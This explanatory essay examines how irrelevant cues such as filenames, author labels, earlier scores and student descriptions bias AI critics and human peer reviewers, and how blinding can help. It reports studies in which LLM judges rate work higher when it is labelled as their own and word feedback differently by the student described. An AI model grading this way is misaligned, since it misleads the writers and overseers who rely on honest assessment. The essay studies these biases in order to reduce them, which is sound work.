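# Blinding and anchoring as guides to unbiased AI feedback

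## The basic ideas of blinding, anchoring and AI criticism

An AI critic is a language model asked to score, rank or comment on a piece of work. Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the work can be anything they can read, such as a school essay, a research paper, a short story or another model's answer. The critic's verdict can depend partly on facts that reveal nothing about the work, such as a name on the file or a mark that somebody gave earlier. Human reviewers have the same weakness, and many journals deal with it by blinding, which means keeping a piece of information from evaluators while they judge.

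*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows the problem in an AI critic. Popov asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 to rate the quality of writing in a 340-word exam answer he had written himself. He sent the same text in 152 separate requests with a neutral filename and 152 with a filename that named Claude as the source, far too many for luck to explain the gap in ratings. The answer averaged 3.56 out of 10 with the neutral filename and 4.25 with the one that named Claude.

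### What the critic takes in and what it gives out

Before a language model answers, the software around it combines several parts into a single input, called the context. The person who reads the answer often sees only one or two of those parts.

| Part of the input | What it holds | Something else it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | A remark that the users are prize-winning novelists |
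| Rubric | The criteria and the scale | Sample answers with their marks |
| The work | The text under judgment | A byline, a page of acknowledgements |
| File names and metadata | Titles, tags, revision numbers | The author's name, a previous score |
| Conversation history | Earlier drafts, questions and replies | The critic's own praise of the last draft |
| The user's remarks | The request itself | "I'm really proud of this one" |

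The model computes its answer from all of this text. A developer can mark off the essay with headings or tags, but the tags are only more text, and a filename above the essay can still affect the score, just as the essay's first sentence can.

How a critic receives a fact matters too. Popov's access service stripped the names from uploaded files, so he wrote the filename into the prompt. He then tried the same exam answer in a different setup, where a second Claude model opened the sessions. The gap disappeared when he supplied the text in the prompt (5.57 for the neutral name, 5.58 for the Claude name) and reversed when he uploaded real files (4.77 against 4.49). This was an exploratory check on one model and one document, but it is a good reason to test a critic in the form people will use.

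The simplest AI critic returns a number. It is called an LLM (large language model) judge, and it usually scores with a rubric and a fixed scale. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), the judges returned a score from 0 to 5, an accept-or-reject verdict, a rationale and a set of flags. An answer needed 4.0 to pass, so a shift of a tenth of a point could decide whether an answer at 3.95 passed. Critics that advise writers return a list of faults and suggestions for the next draft, and their feedback also has a tone. An irrelevant fact could leave the score unchanged and still shorten the list or warm the tone, so comparing scores alone can miss its effect.

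LLM judges do much of their work out of sight, in the development of other models. They score candidate answers, and developers use those scores to train a model toward answers that score well. Kapetanovic and colleagues also mention their use in content moderation and in refinement loops, where a model revises a draft until the judge accepts it.

Academic publishing uses AI critics too. Marginal Revolution's *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium* (2026) quotes an announcement by the company Refine that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society now use its AI-assisted technical checks when they publish papers. Some reviewers also use LLMs when the rules forbid it. At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with over 24,000 papers, some reviewers worked under a ban on LLMs and others under a policy that allowed limited help. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers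 afterwards for *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Of the respondents under the ban, 22.5% reported using an LLM anyway.

Schools use such critics for marking and for advice on writing. Singapore's Education Ministry has a tool called Markly that helps teachers mark geography essays, with English, history and social studies to follow, as Tushara reported in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (2026). Students also use its feedback to revise their assignments.

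### Cues, blinding and anchors

A cue is any information the evaluator receives besides the content of the work, such as a name, a label, an earlier score or an opinion the user has stated. Some cues are useful, such as a note that the writer is nine years old, because good advice depends on the writer's age.

The label effect is the change in score that a stated source or author causes when the work itself stays the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated sets of story ingredients on a scale from 1 to 7. Sets that the prompt described as the judge's own selection averaged about 4.9, while those it attributed to another language model averaged about 4.5. The sets were matched for quality, and who had really chosen them made almost no difference to the ratings.

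Labels do not always change an AI critic's judgement. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) audited two models as manuscript reviewers. Qwen2.5-VL gave an average score of 7.43 with the authors hidden, 7.44 with high-prestige authors and 7.38 with low-prestige ones. The second model's scores also barely changed, and author identity did not affect how many planted or existing errors the models caught.

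Investigators can test whether a cue biases a judgment by using a counterfactual pair, two inputs that are identical except for that cue. Popov's exam answer under two filenames is such a pair. Economists have long tested employers in a similar way, by sending out CVs that differ in the applicant's name. Nobody can read the same CV for the first time twice, so these researchers have to compare averages across many readers. A language model starts each new call with no memory of the last one unless the software supplies it. As *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) points out, an investigator can therefore hold everything else constant and look for bias in a single case. A judgment that stays the same across the pair has counterfactual invariance for that cue, a property with a formal definition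 and its own tests.

The terms for blinding come largely from peer review. Reviewers know who the authors are in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. In both, the authors don't know who the reviewers are. The *American Economic Review* uses single-blind review, according to its *Editorial Policy*. These terms cover only names, but a developer can hide much more from an AI critic, such as last week's score, which the critic may still receive even when the author's name is hidden.

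Last week's score may act as an anchor, a number or verdict that pulls later judgments toward it. In the classic demonstration, which Kapetanovic and colleagues describe, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65.

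Kapetanovic and colleagues looked for the same anchoring effect in LLM judges. They kept the answers fixed and added a note presenting each one as a revision that had earlier scored below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models gave lower marks on average when the note was present, although the earlier score was a random number. The note also contained an attempt number and the word "revision", so it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the score alone.

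### Bias and noise

A language model can give the same work different marks on different runs, so a changed mark does not prove that a cue had an effect. *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that the most consistent model on one benchmark gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

Bias is a shift in one direction, while noise is scatter between repeated judgments of the same thing. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots land close together but off the bull's-eye, so a bystander could guess where the next one will land. A noisy team's shots land all over the target.

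Suppose that an essay deserves a 6, and that three critics each mark it four times.

| Critic | Marks | Average | Bias | Noise (standard deviation) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 5, 7, 5, 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 6, 8, 6, 8 | 7 | +1 | 1 | 2 |

The last column averages the squared distances between each mark and the right one. This average always equals the square of the bias plus the square of the noise. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman calls this equation trivial but extremely important. By this measure critics A and B are equally inaccurate, but they need different treatment, because averaging B's marks gives the right answer and averaging A's doesn't help. Critic C's average settles at 7, and extra calls only make that wrong mark look more certain. *The Coin Flip Judge?*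 (2026) describes the same problem in some real LLM judges, which prefer whichever answer comes first. This preference can skew the majority verdict even over repeated trials.

In practice nobody knows that the essay deserves a 6. A counterfactual pair can be used without knowing the right mark, because it measures only how much a cue shifts the mark. But it cannot detect an error common to both versions. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a possible example, in which AI is generally more lenient than human markers. Hiding the students' names would presumably not correct this.

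The marks for Popov's exam answer contained both bias and noise. Single marks varied around their average with a standard deviation of 0.22 under the neutral filename and 0.42 under the Claude one. One call for each version would give a gap of 0.69 points, give or take about half a point, and the gap would occasionally be reversed. With 152 calls for each version, the uncertainty shrinks to less than a tenth of a point. Three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of all Sonnet's replies in the experiment, so a higher average mainly means that the model picked a higher value more often.

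Averaging over documents can hide a bias. Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, scored Popov's four texts an average of only 0.05 points lower when the file came from "Chen" rather than "Sergey". But Chen's name raised the exam answer's score by 0.24 points and lowered a book excerpt's by 0.35, and neither shift was due to chance variation in a few calls. Although these shifts nearly cancel in the average, the author of either text still faces a bias that running the critic again will not remove.

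### Why good intentions do not suffice

Research on hindsight bias gives reason to doubt the simplest remedy, which is to show the evaluator everything and ask it to disregard what does not matter. Roese and Vohs (2012) describe the bias as an inability, once one knows how an event turned out, to recapture the uncertainty that came before it.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the founding experiments. Students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes for each. Some students were also told which outcome had "really" happened, and for most of them that report was false. These students rated the reported outcome 10.8 percentage points more likely, on average, than students who had been told no outcome. Fischhoff then gave new students the outcome but told them to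 answer as they would have without it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher.

Knowing the outcome also changed which details seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after severe setbacks, even when told to ignore the victory. This makes the bias hard to correct, because an evaluator can lower the final score and still rely on an altered reading of the evidence. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that a famous scholar wrote a paper might assume that a missing step was too obvious to spell out.

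The strength of the effect in this design is open to dispute. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and a mean effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilian participants, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all comparisons. But the evidence for the wider phenomenon comes from much more than one experiment. Roese and Vohs counted over 800 scholarly papers on it.

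A German experiment suggests that it is fairer to say people "cannot reliably" ignore what they know than to say they "cannot". Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, showed people a scenario with its outcome and told them to answer as if they did not know the outcome. On average, they put its probability at 59%. When the same people saw the scenario again without the sentence that gave the outcome, their average fell to 49%, about the same as for readers who had never learned it (50%), although they had not forgotten the outcome. Removing the outcome from the text seems to have helped them ignore it, while the instruction had not.

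Language models also appear to have difficulty ignoring information they have been given. Christian and Mazor told two models to ignore a person's race and gender, or to ignore which side of a dispute the user was on. These instructions did not reliably restore the answers that the models gave without that information. Unlike a person, though, a model can put the question to a fresh copy of itself that never received the information.

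## Deciding which information the critic should ignore

A fresh copy of a model receives only the information someone gives it, so whoever builds a critic has to decide what to leave out. Ballantyne and Celniker (2024) propose a rule for this in *No Peeking*. They wrote it for scientific peer review, but it works for any evaluator answering a question about a piece of work.

### Relevance depends on the question

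Ballantyne and Celniker call information task-relevant when it is good evidence for answering the question the evaluator was asked, and task-irrelevant when it is not. Good evidence makes someone more justified in accepting an answer. Nobody can therefore sort facts into relevant and irrelevant ones before the question is fixed. On the television show *The Voice*, the judges hear each singer's first performance with their backs to the stage, because the question at that point is how well the person sings. Someone casting a musical would need to see the singers too, because their appearance and movement help show whether they suit the part.

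Research reviewers have two broad kinds of task. In what Ballantyne and Celniker call vigilance tasks, they judge whether a manuscript is sound, for instance whether the methods suit the research question. In interestingness tasks, they judge what it would add to the field, such as how new the results are or how many researchers will use them. A fact can matter to one task and be useless for the other. If another group published the same result last year, the new paper is less novel, but that is no reason to think it used the wrong statistical test. An AI critic that gives one overall score for "quality" has to do both tasks at once, which makes it hard to decide what it should ignore. Asking for separate scores makes this easier.

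A fact can also become relevant partway through a review. A study's results are irrelevant to whether its methods were suitable, and a reviewer who dislikes the results may start to find fault with the methods. The results become relevant once the reviewer turns to the conclusions, which is the reason for staged disclosure.

Information that a critic needs can still bias it. Ballantyne and Celniker imagine an old-school reviewer who is annoyed by new statistical methods. He can't assess a paper's analysis without knowing which methods it uses, but knowing this turns him against the paper. An AI critic that disliked second-person stories would have the same problem. Its builder couldn't hide the narration, so they would have to change the rubric or the model.

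People sometimes disagree about whether a fact is relevant. Ballantyne and Celniker give the example of an ethnomusicologist of non-Asian descent who studies music in Tibetan villages. Some colleagues might argue that the researcher's ethnicity affects what the villagers show and say, which would make it relevant to a review of the data. Ballantyne and Celniker leave such questions to each field, but members of a field don't always agree. *What do forensic analysts consider relevant to their decision making?* (Gardner, Kelley and colleagues, 2019) found no consensus among forensic analysts about what is relevant to their work.

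Ballantyne and Celniker defend a norm they call presumptive blinding, under which evaluators should not see information their field judges irrelevant unless hiding it has a significant downside. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to reveal it. They argue that such information cannot improve a judgment and may distort it. They do not promise accuracy in any single case, since an impartial reviewer can still miss a serious flaw, but impartiality removes one source of error and so should make judgments more accurate over many reviews.

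The University of Amsterdam's *Bias is not colour blind* (2025) describes a possible serious downside of blinding, which arises when the scoring tool is itself biased. If a critic marks second-language writers 0.3 points too low, somebody has to know who those writers are to add the 0.3 back. In three experiments with 3,621 participants, fear of looking biased often kept decision-makers from using the information they needed for such a correction. The need for correction is a good reason for someone to have the information, but with a small change to the review process, that person can correct the scores afterwards and the critic can stay blind.

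### What a name is worth

A statistician might object that an author's name is often good evidence of a paper's quality. Ballantyne and Celniker consider an author whose past papers were good 95% of the time. A reviewer whose own judgments are right less often than that would do better to trust the author's record than to read the paper blind. On this view, blinding discards evidence, and the loss is greater when the reviewer is worse at judging the work directly.

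A formula from labour economics gives the size of the effect. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, describe an employer who sees a worker's test score and group, and wants to estimate the worker's true skill. A critic who sees a text and a byline is in the same position. Call the true quality of the work q and the reader's impression x. The impression equals q plus a reading error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of s. Works by this group of authors have an average quality of m, and their true quality varies around m with a standard deviation of t. A sensible estimate mixes the impression with the group's average:

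estimate = w·x + (1 − w)·m

The remaining problem is how much weight, w, to put on the impression. The estimate misses the true quality by w times the reading error plus (1 − w) times the distance between m and q. If the reading error has nothing to do with that distance, the mean squared error is w²s² + (1 − w)²t². Setting the derivative to zero gives w·s² = (1 − w)·t², and therefore

w = t² / (t² + s²)

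A perfect reader has an s of 0 and a w of 1, and should ignore the name. The worse the reader, the more the estimate should rely on the group.

Suppose two equally large groups of authors have averages 0.5 apart, and t is 1 in both. If two works make the same impression, the name should move the estimate by (1 − w) × 0.5. The last two columns compare the error of a reader who uses the name with the error of one who knows only the average of all authors.

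| Reading error (s) | Weight on the impression (w) | Shift due to the name | Mean squared error with the name | Mean squared error without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.200 | 0.202 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.800 | 0.840 |

So the objection is right that a poor reader should give the name a lot of weight. With s at 2, the name should move the estimate by 0.4, which is most of the gap between the groups. But using the name improves accuracy only a little. Hiding it raises the mean squared error by about 5% for the poor reader and about 1% for the good one, because works by authors in the same group differ from each other far more than the two group averages do. Averaging in a second blind reading would help much more, cutting the poor reader's mean squared error from 0.84 to 0.69 if the two readings err independently. Running the same critic twice would help less, because both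 readings share its biases.

Human reviewers seem closer to the poor reader. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, found that two reviewers' scores for the same conference submission had a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.26. If the reviewers' errors are independent, this correlation is an estimate of w. Papers from top-20 institutions later received more citations, but knowing the institution added essentially nothing to the prediction of citations once Uchida used blind scores to control for the submission's content.

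Ballantyne and Celniker reply to the objection on practical grounds. Authors change topics, techniques and collaborators, and some lower their standards after they get tenure. Failed papers often go unpublished, so a public record looks better than the work behind it. An evaluator can't tell when the record is a reliable guide to the new manuscript, so Ballantyne and Celniker conclude that it should count as irrelevant in practice, even if it could be useful in theory.

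This is convincing for an editor with a vague sense of somebody's reputation, but less so for a company that has stored a million submissions, failures included, with their authors and marks. Such a company could estimate m, t and s. But if earlier evaluators favoured famous authors, its estimate of m would be too high for those authors, and the formula would repeat the favouritism. Aigner and Cain assume that employers get the group averages right because those who didn't would lose out to competitors. An AI critic probably faces no similar pressure, since a writer it underrates may simply give up. Human reviewers do not appear to get the averages right either. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2023) found that authors' characteristics influenced reviewers, but that these preferences did not rest on well-calibrated beliefs.

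### Accurate on average and unfair to the author

Even when the group averages are exactly right, people who write equally good papers can get different estimates. Suppose Ana and Ben each write a paper with a true quality of 1. Ana's group averages 0.5, Ben's averages 0, and the reader is the poor one, with a w of 0.2. Over many readings, Ana's paper gets an average estimate of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and Ben's gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. Ben's estimate is 0.4 lower because the other papers in his group are worse on average than those in Ana's.

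The estimates are still right on average for each group. The reader underrates the best papers in Ben's group and overrates the worst, and these errors cancel. But Ben can't close the gap by writing better, because an equally good paper by Ana would still be rated 0.4 higher. Aigner and Cain derive the same result for wages. They decline to call it economic discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity, but they add that paying people this way is not necessarily good social policy.

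A pass mark can be unfair even when two groups have the same average ability. Aigner and Cain give an extreme example, in which a test measures one group's ability perfectly and reveals nothing about the other's. An employer who hires only people with above-average expected ability will hire half of the first group and nobody from the second, because the test gives no reason to rate any of them above average. A critic that judges stories in an unfamiliar dialect less accurately, and allows for this by keeping their scores close to the average, could similarly reject the best of them.

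The case against using the author's name is even simpler when the writer has asked for feedback. The writer wants to know what is wrong with their story, and the average quality of other people's stories doesn't help them revise it. The name is not good evidence of what the text itself shows, so Ballantyne and Celniker's presumption applies. But an editor deciding which of 10,000 manuscripts to open first is estimating their likely quality. The name is real evidence of that, and an editor who hides it gives up a little accuracy for the sake of fairness.

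### One cue, several outputs

A cue may justify changing one part of a critic's feedback but not another. Suppose a user mentions that this is their first story. The critic can reasonably explain what "point of view" means, focus on two problems instead of ten, and describe them gently. But the score should not change, because the story itself is no better.

Counterfactual invariance therefore requires that a particular output stay the same when a particular cue changes. A critic that ignores the user's experience entirely will talk to beginners as if they were editors, while one that lets experience influence everything will give them inflated marks. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a summary of the company's rules for how its models should behave, says the models should work to understand the user's goals and give critical feedback when appropriate. These aims are compatible if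 the goals affect the advice but not the verdict.

Each of the critic's outputs also needs its own test for bias. HealthDay's *Reviewers More Likely to Accept Single-Blind Manuscripts* describes a trial by Okike and colleagues in which 87% of reviewers recommended acceptance when they could see the prestigious authors' names, compared with 68% when they could not. Reviewers who saw the names also rated the methods more highly. But the two groups found similar numbers of errors, so a test that only counted errors would have missed the effect of the names.

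Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, show that personal details can affect what a critic says about the work as well as how it talks to the writer. They asked four older language models, including GPT-4o, to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders. They kept the essays the same but added a sentence about the student to the prompt. When this sentence described a student who exceeded academic standards, the models used words such as "compelling" and "nuanced" more often. When it described one who fell short of them, the models more often used "unclear", "vague" and "error", even though who wrote an essay has no bearing on whether its argument is clear.

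Some of the other changes are easier to defend. The models wrote "let's" and "great" more often for students described as unmotivated, and a warmer tone may suit such students. But they also used "structure" and "clarity" less than they did for motivated students, although the essays had the same structure in both conditions. A student described as an English language learner got more comments on spelling and grammar. The words most typical of this feedback rose from 4.9% to about 8.7% of the words counted, while "evidence", "argument" and "counterargument" became rarer. This student may need extra help with English, but it shouldn't replace being told that the argument lacks evidence. Tan and colleagues analysed the wording of the comments and did not measure whether students learned less from them, so harm is plausible but has not been shown.

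A workable rule is to keep the score and the underlying list of faults the same for every user, and to use facts about the user to decide which faults to mention first, how much to explain and how to phrase the advice. If the critic leaves out a serious fault to spare a beginner's feelings, it should at least say there is more to fix.

### An inventory for two tasks

Here these distinctions are applied to nine common cues and two tasks. One critic scores a short story on how well it works for its intended readers. Another reviews a technical paper and scores only its soundness, meaning how well the methods and arguments support the conclusions. The verdicts below are for the score, and "contested" means that reasonable people disagree or that the answer depends on the work.

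| Cue | Short story | Technical paper |
|---|---|---|
| Author's name | Hide: the sentences are the same whoever wrote them | Hide: a famous name can't repair a faulty method |
| Institution | Hide: a writing school's reputation is not part of the story | Hide in most fields; contested where the researcher's position may affect the data |
| AI-made label | Contested: some readers value a story as a person's expression | Hide: human authors make unsound arguments too |
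| Earlier score | Hide: a second opinion should be independent | Hide: for the same reason |
| User's opinion | Hide: pride in a story doesn't improve it | Hide: confidence in a proof doesn't make it valid |
| Genre | Show: a farce and a ghost story aim at different effects | Show: a proof and a drug trial need different checks |
| Audience | Show: a story for eight-year-olds needs words they know | Hide: a fallacy is a fallacy for every reader |
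| Draft number | Hide: readers get the text without its history | Hide: a tenth draft can still contain an error |
| Layout | Contested: a gap may be deliberate or an accident of the software | Hide the template; show equations, tables and figures |

The earlier score is relevant by Ballantyne and Celniker's definition, because a competent reader's mark is good evidence of quality, and often better evidence than a name. It is still worth hiding because somebody may want to combine the two marks later. If the first reader gives a 4 and the second, having seen it, moves from 7 to 5, the average is 4.5 instead of 5.5, and the first reader's opinion has counted more than once. It is better to collect the marks separately and average them afterwards. The critic also can't tell whether the earlier mark came from a careful reader or, as in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, from a random number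 generator.

The AI-made label raises a disagreement about values that no experiment can settle. Magazine editors who only want to know whether the prose is good should hide the label from the critic. Organisers of a competition for human writers need to know whether an entry was AI-made, but they can check that themselves without telling the critic. Some readers, though, think that part of a story's worth lies in somebody having meant it, and for them a blind score leaves out something important. Whoever runs the critic should decide which kind of worth it should measure, and tell the writers. For technical papers, the label is more like an author's name. Even if machine-written papers turned out to contain more invented references, it would be sensible to check the references in every paper.

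A builder can often hide a cue and still supply the useful fact behind it. An institution's name might suggest the authors had access to a good microscope, but they can state its model in the methods section. The ethnomusicologist can explain which languages the interviews were in and how the villagers came to take part. This won't satisfy colleagues who think ethnicity matters in itself, so the table still lists such cases as contested.

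A user's opinion may also contain useful information. "I'm sure Lemma 3 is wrong" includes both a verdict and a place to look, so the software can drop the verdict and ask the critic to check Lemma 3. It should also keep the user's aims. If the writer wants the story to be funny, the critic needs to know this to judge whether the jokes work, but the writer's belief that they work doesn't help.

Genre is relevant to the critic's judgment but can also bias it. A critic that gives low marks to all romances is like the reviewer who hates new statistical methods. Hiding the word "romance" would do little, because the plot reveals the genre. The builder can instead write a rubric for each genre and check whether experienced romance readers agree with the marks.

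Whether a critic should know the audience and draft number depends on what it is asked to produce. The intended readers of a technical paper don't affect whether its proof is valid, but a critic needs to know who they are to say which steps need more explanation or how much the paper would interest the field. A critic that knows a story is a first draft can reasonably discuss the plot before the punctuation. If a journal asks whether a revised paper resolves the last round's objections, the reviewer needs to see those objections.

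Whether the critic should see the layout depends on the work. A journal's official template makes a paper look finished, but it is no evidence that the results are right. Papers can therefore all be converted to the same plain format without affecting a judgment of their soundness, as long as the equations and figures survive. Converting a story this way can damage it. If the author has told the story through text messages, or left half a page blank where a character stops speaking, the layout is part of the work and the critic should see it.

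## Hiding who wrote technical work

Reviewers tend to judge a technical paper more favourably when they can see that a famous person wrote it. The most striking evidence concerns a single finance paper by Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel Memorial Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so reviewers had no reason to favour either man for his institution.

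### One paper under two names

For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues had a journal editor invite about 3,300 researchers to review a paper by Smith and Inoua. Each reviewer saw a version that named only Smith, only Inoua or neither as the author. The main comparison used 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations named no author, so the name could not affect who agreed to take part.

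| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Advised rejection | Advised acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |

Compared with naming no author, naming Smith roughly halved the share of rejections, and naming the unknown Inoua raised it by 17 percentage points. Reviewers also answered six questions about the manuscript, including whether the data supported its conclusions and whether its figures were appropriate. The version with Smith's name got better answers on all six, although reviewers could have checked these things in the paper. They had little reason to flatter him, since he would never learn who they were. Huber and colleagues think it more likely that his reputation created a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others.

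The result was less clear when the invitation already named the author. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. But those who agreed to review Inoua's paper were a milder group. Their verdicts were not significantly harsher than those of reviewers who never saw a name, while Smith kept his advantage. An AI critic does not choose which papers it reviews, so the 313 reports are the better guide to how an author's name might affect its reviews.

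This experiment used only one paper and an extreme contrast between its authors. It shows that an author's name can have a very large effect, but not how large the effect is for ordinary papers and authors.

### A conference with two sets of reviewers

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) studied 500 papers submitted to a conference on web search and data mining. Nearly every paper had two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores to estimate each paper's quality, and checked whether the other reviewers favoured certain authors more than this quality would justify.

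A paper's odds of a positive recommendation were 1.63 times as high if it had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university and 2.10 times as high if it came from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a paper has a 30% chance of a positive recommendation, multiplying its odds by 1.63 raises the chance to 41%, and multiplying them by 2.10 raises it to 47%. The company's name helped a paper about as much as raising its quality by 0.92 standard deviations.

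Reviewers gave almost the same average score in both groups, −2.07 with names and −1.90 without, on a scale from −6 to 6. Names helped some papers relative to others without making reviewers more generous overall, so comparing the two averages would not have revealed the bias.

After the reviewers had entered their scores, the conference showed everyone the authors' names and let them discuss the papers. The formerly blind reviewers changed 41 scores and the others changed 32, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is mildly encouraging for staged disclosure, because the blind reviewers were not clearly more likely than the others to change their scores after learning the authors' names.

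However, *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that the test Tomkins and colleagues used for their main result can indicate a bias where none exists, partly because blind scores measure quality with error.

Suppose that famous authors' papers really are one point better on average and that every reviewer is fair. Reviewers who see the names will then score these papers one point higher, as they should. To avoid mistaking this for bias, the analysis must subtract the true difference in quality, but it has only the blind scores to estimate it. At WSDM, the quality scores of two blind reviewers had a correlation of 0.38. The average of two such scores has a reliability of

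2 × 0.38 / (1 + 0.38) = 0.55

In a simple linear model, adjusting for that average removes only about 55% of the true difference. The remaining 0.45 of a point looks like favouritism, even though everybody was fair.

A second problem is that WSDM reviewers bid for the papers they wanted. Those who could see names bid for fewer papers and favored papers from top universities and companies. Some may have asked for a paper because they admired its author's earlier work. The two groups of reviewers therefore differed in more than whether they knew the names. Both problems make the size of the WSDM reviewers' bias uncertain, though neither proves that the reviewers were fair.

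### What changed when a neuroscience conference hid names

Uchida avoided both problems in an experiment at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference that received 657 submissions for its 2020 meeting. Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see the authors' names or not, and gave each submission to two reviewers from each group. The reviewers did not bid on submissions. They read a two-page summary of each one and scored it from 1 to 10. Since both groups scored the same submissions, Uchida could measure the effect of names without estimating quality first.

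| Person who submitted the work | Average score with names | Average score without names |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| From a top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| From a lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

At Cosyne, hiding authors' names shrank the gap between students' and non-students' scores from 0.53 to 0.18 points. Non-students' scores fell, while students' scores hardly changed. Showing names therefore mainly helped established researchers, whereas in Huber and colleagues' experiment an unknown author did worse when named than when anonymous.

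The gap between institutions fell from 0.79 to 0.54, but the evidence for this change is weaker than for student status. Uchida tested four traits, which raises the chance of a false alarm. After correction, the p-value was 0.07 for student status and 0.18 for institution. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if names had no effect.) The effects on men's and women's scores were too uncertain to draw a conclusion from.

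Small changes in scores can greatly change who gets accepted. The conference took about 61% of submissions. If it had used only the scores from reviewers who saw names, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to get in than comparable non-students. With only blind scores, the difference would have been 1 point. Hiding names hardly changed the gap between institutions at this acceptance rate, because names mattered most for papers well above the cut-off. At a 30% acceptance rate, it would have cut that gap from 17 points to 7. How much a bias in an AI critic affects outcomes could therefore depend on the pass mark.

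Hiding the names did not lead reviewers to choose worse papers. Uchida collected citations five years later and found that blind scores predicted them as well as non-blind scores did. With either kind of score, a paper scored 10 percentiles higher ranked about 2.6 percentiles higher in citations. The papers that blind review would have accepted had at most about 5 fewer citations on average, and the sample mean was 26. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality. Well-known authors may attract them for reasons besides merit, but that would make blind review look worse than it is.

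Blind reviewers did not seem to put in less effort either. Their comments were about as long, and those who answered a later survey reported spending a similar amount of time on each submission.

### Why reviewers favoured some authors

Reviewers might favour established researchers because they expect better papers from them, because they want something besides good papers, or because they simply prefer those researchers. To separate these explanations, Uchida returned to Cosyne in 2024 and asked reviewers to predict how many citations each submission would get and whether it would be published. The reviewers also rated how engaging the talk would be, and how much the author and the conference would gain from acceptance.

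These answers showed how closely each belief was tied to the score. For example, when a reviewer expected a talk to be one point more engaging on a five-point scale, the submission's score was 0.69 points higher, with the other beliefs held equal. Uchida combined weights like this one with the scores and citations from the first experiment, using blind scores to measure a submission's content. The blind scores were even noisier than those at WSDM, but nearly every submission had two, and Uchida used each to correct for the error in the other.

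The table breaks down, by factor, the gap in scores from reviewers who saw names. A negative number means the factor lowered the scores of students, or of people from lower-ranked institutions, relative to everyone else. The totals adjust for other traits, so they differ slightly from the raw gaps.

| Source of the gap | Students | Lower-ranked institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the submission | −0.17 | −0.54 |
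| Accurate beliefs about quality | +0.08 | about 0 |
| Mistaken beliefs about quality | −0.13 | +0.06 |
| Other aims, such as a good talk | −0.33 | +0.25 |
| Unexplained | +0.10 | −0.49 |
| Total | −0.45 | −0.73 |

For students, the largest factor was the reviewers' other aims, especially avoiding the duller talks they expected students to give. Mistaken beliefs may also have contributed. Reviewers expected students' submissions to get about 5 fewer citations than equally good ones by non-students, while the real difference was about 0.5. But this part of the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance.

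Most of the gap between institutions came from the submissions themselves. The rest was not due to reviewers' beliefs about quality, and their other aims favoured people from lower-ranked institutions. That leaves 0.49 points unexplained. Uchida describes this as consistent with animus, meaning a dislike of one group or a preference for another. Animus is too strong a word for this evidence, because the unexplained part includes everything the model left out, and its true value could be zero. The analysis also assumes that reviewers in 2024 formed their beliefs in much the same way as reviewers in 2019.

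Hiding names removes all of these influences, including the wish for engaging talks. That wish is reasonable for a conference, but Cosyne had asked its reviewers to judge significance, originality, clarity and relevance. An organiser who also cares about talks can ask about them separately, after the reviewers have scored the work.

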